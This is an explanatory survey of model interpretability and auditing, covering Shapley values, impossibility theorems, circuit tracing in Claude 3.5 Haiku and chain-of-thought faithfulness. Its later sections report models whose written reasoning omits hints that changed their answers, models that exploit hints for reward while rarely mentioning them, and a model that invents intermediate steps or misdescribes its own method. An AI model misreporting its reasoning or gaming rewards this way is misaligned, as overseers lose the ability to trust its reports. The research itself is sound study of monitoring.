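Finding one bad cue is easier than showing that a model has no others. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and follows a sensible rule, except that it reverses its decision for one exact combination of answers. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The chance that 10,000 random queries include the exception is

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^10,000 ≈ 0.0095

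or about 1 percent. In the other 99 percent of cases, the examiner ends up with 10,000 outputs that fit both the sensible rule and the rule with the exception. Submitting every combination would settle the matter here, but this is impractical with many more features and impossible with a feature that can take any value on a continuous scale. Someone reading the model as a decision tree would find the exception at the end of a branch 20 questions long.

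An exception that is rare among random queries may be common among real people. If the 20 features are illnesses, "no" to all of them could describe a large share of patients. Querying real cases would reveal this exception but can't rule out others. To rule them out, the examiner has to assume something about the model, such as that its output never changes abruptly, and no finite set of outputs can prove such an assumption.

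### Different models with the same summary

Examiners usually summarize a model's outputs rather than report thousands of them, and models that behave differently can have identical summaries. The table compares two such models, x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, at the point (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the baseline for the Shapley values.

| | x₁·x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
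| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output if x₁ drops to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The prediction and Shapley values alone don't show whether setting x₁ to 0 would halve the output, as it does for the average of x₁ and x₂, or reduce it to 0, as it does for their product. Gradients distinguish these two models at (1, 1), since they are 0.5 and 0.5 for the average but 1 and 1 for the product. But they don't distinguish the product from x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has the same output and gradient at that point.

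Conversely, models that treat every real case alike can get different summaries. One example is the three models for the lender that recorded each income twice, with weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3). For an applicant with 3 in both columns, where each column averages 2, the Shapley values with independent replacement equal these weights. An applicant who received (5, −3) would conclude that their bank income had counted heavily against them. The differences come entirely from queries that pair a tax income of 3 with a bank income of 2, or the reverse, combinations that no applicant has.

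Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that when two features are always equal, a developer can give a sufficiently flexible model the desired Shapley values by changing its outputs on impossible inputs, without altering its prediction for any real case.

### Rudin's argument from fidelity

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". The argument has four steps:

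1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce what the black box does.
2. If it did so perfectly, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.
3. An explanation that people can understand, of a model that they can't, must therefore differ from the model for some inputs.
4. The recipient doesn't know which inputs these are, so they can't be sure that the explanation is right in their own case. They therefore can't trust the black box either.

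Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time. If a lender had 1,000 applicants, the explanation would be wrong for 100 of them, and no applicant would know whether they were one of the 100.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A black defendant would then be told that the model predicted their arrest because of their race, although the model never used it. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions".

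A heat map can be accurate and still explain very little, because it shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

The argument that explanations must contain errors because they can't be perfectly faithful is sound for surrogates that have to cover the whole model. If a simple surrogate matched the model everywhere, it would make sense to use the surrogate instead. The argument's opening premise is weaker, because many explanations aren't meant to replace the model. "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved your loan" gives a single fact about the lender's model and leaves out almost everything else, but it contains no error.

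*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that incomplete local explanations can supply hypotheses about a model and reveal edge cases, as long as researchers state their limits and test them empirically. It compares these explanations to the judgments of human experts, which scientists have learned to use with safeguards even though experts are also prone to confirmation bias. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also responds to Rudin's argument, and notes a separate objection that post-hoc explanations are often too shallow to help anyone, even if they are true.

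Rudin's worry about trust still applies when people infer more than an explanation states. The rejected applicant may assume that avoiding missed payments will still be enough next year, when their income and debts have changed. Whether a partial explanation is adequate therefore depends on the question someone wants to answer with it.

### When attributions can't answer the question

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, which matters to an applicant who wants a different decision. They also examined whether the output responds to a feature at all, which matters to a developer who suspects that an X-ray model uses a watermark.

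Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

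Suppose a person uses only the attributions to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising income helps" and "raising income hurts". Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same probability when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

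specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing. The theorem applies if the model could be any function in a fairly rich class that includes ordinary neural networks, and the baseline includes values outside the range the person is asking about.

An example with one feature shows why. Two lenders' models use only income, and the baseline is an income of 20,000.

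| Income | Approval score, lender A | Approval score, lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 35,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 40,000 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 45,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both cases, even though earning more would help this applicant with lender A and hurt them with lender B. The proof generalizes this example. Whatever a model does near the applicant, someone can change its behavior farther away so that the attribution takes any chosen value.

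A zero attribution is equally ambiguous, because a curve can rise and fall between the baseline and the applicant and end at the height where it started. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's results, which doesn't follow in general.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained models cause such trouble in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions would have led to the right answers. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients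 and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less informative because they treated every pixel as a feature, and few people need to know the effect of a single pixel.

The correct answers in this experiment also came from querying the models, at 20 queries per feature. The theorem is thus an objection to compressing the outputs into one number per feature, and someone with a definite question can often query the model about it directly. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of a feature, and a developer wants to know whether it changes by at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test with n random queries that never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

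1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the chance of detection after n queries is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give a 92 percent chance. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number of queries needed rises to roughly 20,000. The limit L is again an assumption about the model that the developer has to justify in some other way.

### Disagreement between methods

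Most people who use these methods run several and hope the results agree, rather than starting from one precise question. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy was a reason for the decision according to one explanation and a reason against it according to another.

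Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their measures included rank agreement, the share of top features that two explanations place at the same rank. If two lists of five features match only in first and fourth place, their rank agreement is 0.4. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On images, the results depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method for estimating Shapley values, ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

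Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the loan regression, the gradients are the weights, so they rank debt ratio first (−3), missed payments second (−0.8) and income last (0.05). Multiplying each weight by the applicant's value puts missed payments first (−1.6), with debt ratio (−1.5) and income (+1.5) tied in size behind it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same products. Both rankings are exact. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that, in their tabular data, Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input and disagreed strongly with the plain gradient. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative only if the two methods use the same baseline, the same way of replacing features and the same kind of perturbation.

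Other disagreements come from the random sampling in LIME and KernelSHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this noise, then tested whether converting exact ages into age ranges changed the attributions by more than the noise. KernelSHAP's attribution for age did so in all six conditions and LIME's in only two, though the ranking of the features hardly changed. The predicted class changed in only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of cases, so an attribution can shift even when the decision stays the same.

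Attributions can also differ because equally good models work differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can agree in their predictions and still receive different attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a proof, checked by the computer program Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. In the example of the lender with two income columns, a faithful ranking puts tax income first for the model with weights (2, 0) and bank income first for the one with (0, 2). A stable ranking has to be the same for both, since the two models predict equally well. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two incomes unranked, which makes it incomplete. The problem also affects white-box methods, because someone who reads the weights finds the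 same reversal.

Agreement between explanations doesn't prove they are accurate either. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 models that predicted wine quality about equally well. LIME ranked the same feature highest for nearly every model and wine, while Shapley values showed more variation. The paper suggests that LIME's simple local fits tend to pick out one dominant feature, although the models may really have relied most on the same feature in this simple dataset. When the researchers altered a feature, neither method was always right about which way the prediction would move.

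Practitioners have no established way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked how they would resolve conflicts. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

Numerical quality scores may not help. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling their curves, then checked how often various scores rated the originals higher. A score called faithfulness correlation rated the original higher 98 percent of the time. Two common scores that are higher for explanations concentrated on a few features rated the damaged version higher about two thirds of the time.

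### Conditions for an informative local explanation

Developers can also build models that mislead people who rely on these explainers. Günther and colleagues show that a local explanation can be uninformative even when its provider is honest and calculates it exactly.

One test of whether an explanation is informative starts with what the recipient already knows, which is one prediction and perhaps the type of model. The explanation passes if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other cases that was possible given that knowledge. This is a very low standard, but several popular methods don't meet it unless the recipient knows that the model is simple.

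| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| Shapley values with independent replacement | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a fixed limit |
| Counterfactual found by an ordinary search | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a fixed limit |
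| Closest possible counterfactual | None of the classes above | No limit is needed |

The closest counterfactual is an exception because it covers a whole region. If the nearest rejected application is a certain distance away, the model must accept every application closer than that. Practical search programs aren't guaranteed to find the nearest one, so their results usually belong in the row above.

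The depth limit matters for trees because a tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves and thus at most eight different outputs. Once the known predictions account for all the leaves, the tree can no longer produce arbitrary Shapley values. A tree of unlimited depth can give any number of other applicants their own tiny leaves, with any predictions, without changing the original applicant's Shapley values. It can make exceptions like the single one in the 20-feature model as often as necessary. Günther and colleagues proved that collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

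These results concern certainty. After 10,000 consistent explanations, a strange model may be very unlikely but still possible, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work. The favourable results are also limited, because although every real tree has a finite depth, the proof for a tree of depth 20 uses samples of more than a million cases. Knowing the depth limit may therefore be of little practical use. Günther and colleagues still consider these explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, where a wrong guess does little harm. They object to using them when recipients need to rely on the conclusion, and recommend that providers also disclose how complex or stable the model is.

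### Measurements from 2026

Two studies from September 2026 measured how much explanations convey about models trained on real data. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine on a US health survey with 442,067 respondents to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Because this model is transparent, they could calculate the importance of each feature exactly from the model's own terms. They then treated the model as a black box and checked whether LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the features in the same order.

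Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of feature pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. KernelSHAP ordered about 86 percent of pairs correctly with 25 explanation samples (τ = 0.72) and about 94 percent with 500 (τ = 0.87). LIME stayed near 81 percent (τ ≈ 0.63) however many samples it used. About six of the ten features LIME ranked highest were in the true top ten, an overlap of 0.45 when shared features are counted as a fraction of all those on either list.

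KernelSHAP therefore recovered most of the ranking, but it required computation that reading the model directly does not. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in definition, because the model also contains terms for pairs of features, and different methods can divide a pair's effect differently. The study compared importance averaged over many people, so it doesn't show how accurate the explanation was for any one respondent.

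Selbæk and Hammer tested whether someone could rebuild a model's predictions from an explanation. They used 13 real datasets and four types of opaque model. For partial dependence and accumulated local effects, they added up the heights of the feature curves at a new case's values. For SHAP and LIME, they first averaged the attributions of training cases with similar feature values to get a curve. On the classification tasks, they compared the rebuilt predictors with models trained in the usual way.

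| Predictor | AUC on the true outcomes |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. A user of an opaque model with SHAP explanations keeps the higher accuracy, and the explanations convey nearly as much about the task as the additive model does. They add that the results don't show whether people can audit or contest such a system.

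However, the AUC figures are weak evidence of fidelity. The linear model reached 0.883 without any information about the opaque models, so a predictor can score well and still describe them badly. Selbæk and Hammer also measured how much of the variation in the opaque models' outputs each rebuilt predictor reproduced. The figures were 80 percent for SHAP, 71 for accumulated local effects, 70 for partial dependence and 54 for LIME. LIME's figure was low partly because its curves were too flat, and rescaling them raised it to 76 percent.

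Much of the loss comes from interactions between features, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent. If a model computes the product x₁·x₂, for example, both partial dependence curves can be flat, and the predictor rebuilt from them would then return the same value for every case. Correlated features cause further losses. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, partial dependence curves reproduced 91 percent of the variation in a random forest's outputs but only 54 percent for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but have not tested, that the network's outputs become extreme for the unrealistic feature combinations that partial dependence requires, while a forest can only return averages of values it has learned from real cases.

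## Large neural networks, whose weights can be seen but not read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If its weights are public, an examiner can see the whole calculation, but nobody can follow its billions of multiplications. White-box researchers therefore look inside the network for larger parts that people can name, which they call mechanistic interpretability.

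Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activations, and each neuron supplies one of them. Neurons are hard to interpret individually, though they are the obvious units to start with, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them.

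### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. To build one for verb tense, researchers run thousands of labelled sentences through the network, record the activations at one layer and train the classifier to predict tense from them. If the classifier does well on new sentences, that layer contains information about tense. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the network may still not use this information. The lender's model with weights of 2 for tax income and 0 for bank income is an extreme case. A probe could read bank income perfectly from the model's inputs, although the model multiplies it by zero.

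A probe also finds only concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that breaks each list of activations into a few active entries from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the list from those entries. Researchers call the entries "features" too, although these dictionary features are patterns inside the network rather than input variables like income. In the version that Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) use in *XNNTAB*, the calculation for a list of activations h is

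s = ReLU(M·h + b)

ĥ = Mᵀ·s

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, s holds the strengths of the dictionary features, and ĥ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts M and b to make ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of s at zero.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Someone who sees −0.5 on the first neuron can't tell B from C. If the rows of M are these three directions and b is zero, the activations h = (−0.5, 0.87) give M·h = (−0.5, 1, −0.5). ReLU turns this into s = (0, 1, 0), so only B is active, and Mᵀ rebuilds the activations exactly. If A and B occur together, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and s becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right concepts are active in s, but Mᵀ rebuilds only (0.25, 0.43), half the original activations.

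People usually name a dictionary feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several recurring faults in these dictionaries. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. One concept can split into several narrow ones, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. The same network can therefore have several readable descriptions, much as several sets of weights fitted the lender's data.

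### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state first, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out, they proceeded as follows:

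1. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces what a layer's neurons do to their inputs. It had 30 million dictionary features across all layers.
2. For this prompt, they added an error term wherever the transcoder's result differed from the original's. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later ones, drew the influences as a graph and removed the weak links.
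4. They labelled the features and grouped those with similar roles.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the surrogate produced in step 2 behaves identically to the original model only on the given input. The surrogate's error terms guarantee this match, so the match is not evidence that the graph describes the original model's mechanism.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin". The graph also had direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

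Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph by intervening in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named capitals of other states. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with the "California" features from the same prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to Sacramento. A model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would not have given this answer.

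The design of the interventions guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the changes in internal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento, as the most important evidence.

They do not say how much of the Dallas computation the graph leaves out. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures the unexplained share for newer transcoders on 100 prompts. In the best of four designs, 62 percent of the prompt's influence on the answer passed only through dictionary features. The other 38 percent passed through at least one error term, which nobody can interpret.

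A second score, which looks more favourable, measures how much of the direct input to each point in the graph comes from tokens and dictionary features rather than errors. The same design reached 90 percent. The two results are compatible because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the influence at each step comes from errors, only about 59 percent (0.9⁵) is free of them after five steps. Neither score covers the attention patterns, which the method takes from the original without explaining. The design also had about 360 active dictionary features per token, so even the explained part is far too large to read in full.

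### Networks with readable parts

Developers can instead build a network around parts that people can read. In a concept bottleneck model, one stage converts the input into scores for named concepts, and a second stage computes the output from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum. A model that rates the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays might give "bone spurs" 0.8 and "narrowed joint" 0.5. With weights of 2 and 3, the severity is 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1. A radiologist who sees no spurs can set the "bone spurs" score to 0, and the severity falls to 1.5.

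A bottleneck of named concepts can lower accuracy by discarding information that those concepts don't cover. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes variants that add a second, unnamed channel for this information, so part of the prediction bypasses the concepts.

Information can also leak through the named concepts. If the first stage passes on 0.81 instead of "yes", the exact number can carry information about the X-ray that has nothing to do with bone spurs. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), passing on probabilities raises accuracy, but leakage can make the concept scores misleading and undermine corrections like the radiologist's. To address this, the paper uses a written caption as the bottleneck and keeps the two stages independent.

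Madsen and colleagues applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and inserted a concept layer just before the output. The contributions of the concepts and an unnamed remainder add up exactly to each token's score, as the terms of an additive model do. But an ordinary network, which nobody can read, still calculates which concepts are active.

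On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the concept layer alone. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made performance slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale.

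Another approach is to force most of a network's weights to zero during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the parts needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a similar training loss. Disabling those parts severely impaired performance on the tasks, which confirmed that the network depended on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual weights that remain, far more than in ordinary networks.

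For tabular data, Elhadri and colleagues built XNNTab, a neural network with a sparse autoencoder near the end. Everything after the autoencoder's features is linear, so the output is a weighted sum of those features. A separate program then looks for a rule to describe each feature, such as "20 or younger and working at most 24.5 hours a week". The table compares XNNTab with other models by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the classes.

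| Dataset | XNNTab | XGBoost | Better of logistic regression and decision tree | Dictionary features active per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.795 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 28.7 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 33 |
| Credit | 0.700 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 3.3 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 32 |
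| Cars | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 27 |

XNNTab scores at most 0.02 below XGBoost on six datasets and 0.064 below it on forest cover. Elhadri and colleagues also compared it with two readable models, but not with additive models such as the EBM, which usually perform better than those two.

XNNTab's rules describe its dictionary features only roughly, although it is presented as fully interpretable. The rule about young part-time workers covers 43 percent of the training cases that strongly activated its feature. The program finds no rule for some features, but the network still uses them. A prediction about forest cover involves 115 active features on average, more than most people would read.

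Rules in XNNTab are short, with 2.4 conditions on average, but that doesn't show that people can understand the network. Colin, Oliver and Serre make a similar point about image models in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (September 2026). They argue that researchers have focused almost entirely on building and comparing explanation methods and have hardly asked whether the models themselves are becoming easier to understand. They want independent evaluators to test this, because experts may confirm what they already expect.

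### Changing the prompt

The black-box strategy works on a language model much as it does on a loan model. The examiner changes part of the prompt and compares the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor could submit 500 questions twice, once with "I am a conservative" and once with "I am a liberal", and might find that the answers differ in 60 pairs.

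Some of these differences may be noise, because language models usually choose tokens partly at random. The auditor should also submit 500 pairs of identical prompts. If the outputs differ in 20 of those pairs, the political label probably accounts for about 40 of the 60 differences.

### The model's own explanation

Anyone can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply may read like a white-box explanation, but it is another output and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

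Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

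The graph only partly describes the addition, but an intervention supported the route it shows for final digits. The same "6 + 9" feature was active when the model completed a citation with the year 1995. Replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the year to 1998. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

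Many newer models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before their final answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether these steps mention what changed the answer. He gave each of 12 models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint attributed an answer to the user or an authority, and another hid the answer in the question's metadata.

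A hint counted as influential if it changed the model's answer, which happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints. Young then checked how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study with the same kinds of hint had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) and to the user's opinion (53.9 percent), although Young had expected especially low rates for hints in metadata and grading code.

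These rates depend on how the examiner defines an acknowledgment. Young used a text search followed by a panel of three language models. When he classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates varied by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40 and 90 percent is much larger.

A person who sees only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found references to the hints in 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the gap could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a chain of thought may mention a hint only to reject it.

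Hint experiments check only whether a chain of thought mentions one planted influence, so a chain can pass and still misdescribe the rest of the computation. Other researchers have cut chains short or inserted mistakes into the steps to see whether the answer changed. According to Young, the effect varied considerably between tasks. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it.

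In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found internal representations of concepts that Claude uses in reasoning but doesn't write down, for instance when it notices a bug in code. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that these representations are separate from both the written chain of thought and a far larger volume of automatic computation. Even an accurate chain of thought would therefore cover only part of what happens inside the model.

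A chain of thought can be useful without being complete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought may help people monitor a model as long as it correlates with dangerous behaviour. If it contains a plan to cheat on a test, a supervisor has good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating. In the earlier study of Claude and DeepSeek, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

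### What access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than permission to submit prompts. They distinguish several levels of access:

- Black-box access covers inputs and outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations.
- White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets auditors train the model further.
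- Outside-the-box access covers the developer's training data, documentation, code and internal test results.

One argument for white-box access is that a finite number of queries can't rule out failures. White-box access helps auditors search for failures more efficiently, because they can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail instead of trying changes blindly. This kind of search on models with public weights produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are not public.

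Further training can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. An auditor who can only submit prompts may miss these abilities, which matter if someone steals the model or the developer lets customers retrain it.

Neither of these techniques requires anyone to understand the network. The auditor uses the weights to find better inputs or to modify the model, then judges the outputs. Much of the case for white-box access is therefore that it makes black-box testing more powerful, which holds even if no one can interpret the weights.

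The case for reading the internals is weaker. Casper and colleagues suggest that if a classifier can't tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any set of sample answers. But the classifier may be too simple to find the information, and even if it does find it, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods have a significant chance of missing a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should only slightly reassure an auditor. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

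*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves and carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues mainly about where to start.

Developers object to wider access mainly because auditors might leak the model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules and laws on conflicts of interest. The interface is the less settled option because some internal quantities would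 let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and in 2024 designing an interface that was both flexible and secure was still an open research problem.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to report, in every audit, what access they had to the model and which methods they used. A finding of no sycophancy is stronger evidence if it comes from a search with gradients and further training than if it comes from testing 500 pairs of prompts.

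## Whether explanations help people to judge a model

An explanation can describe a model exactly and still fail to help the person who receives it. Researchers have tested this by giving people explanations and measuring what they do with them. Their experiments measure four different outcomes:

- *Simulation* is predicting what the model will output for a new case.
- *Error detection* is noticing that a particular output is wrong.
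- *Calibrated reliance* is following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong.
- *Joint performance* is how often the person's final decisions are right when they use the model.

An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a loan officer receives 100 recommendations to approve or reject, and 80 of them are right.

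| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that the officer follows | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that the officer overrules | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With the explanations, the officer's score rises to 80 correct decisions in 100, but the officer catches half as many of the model's errors. The model itself is right 80 times in 100, so an officer who followed every recommendation without looking would do just as well. If the model were right only 60 times in 100, the same change in habits would lower the officer's score from 67 to 65.

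### Estimating apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The two-feature version was:

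price = 350,000 · bathrooms + 1,000 · square feet − 260,000

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature version without its weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, although on average everyone would have done better by copying them.

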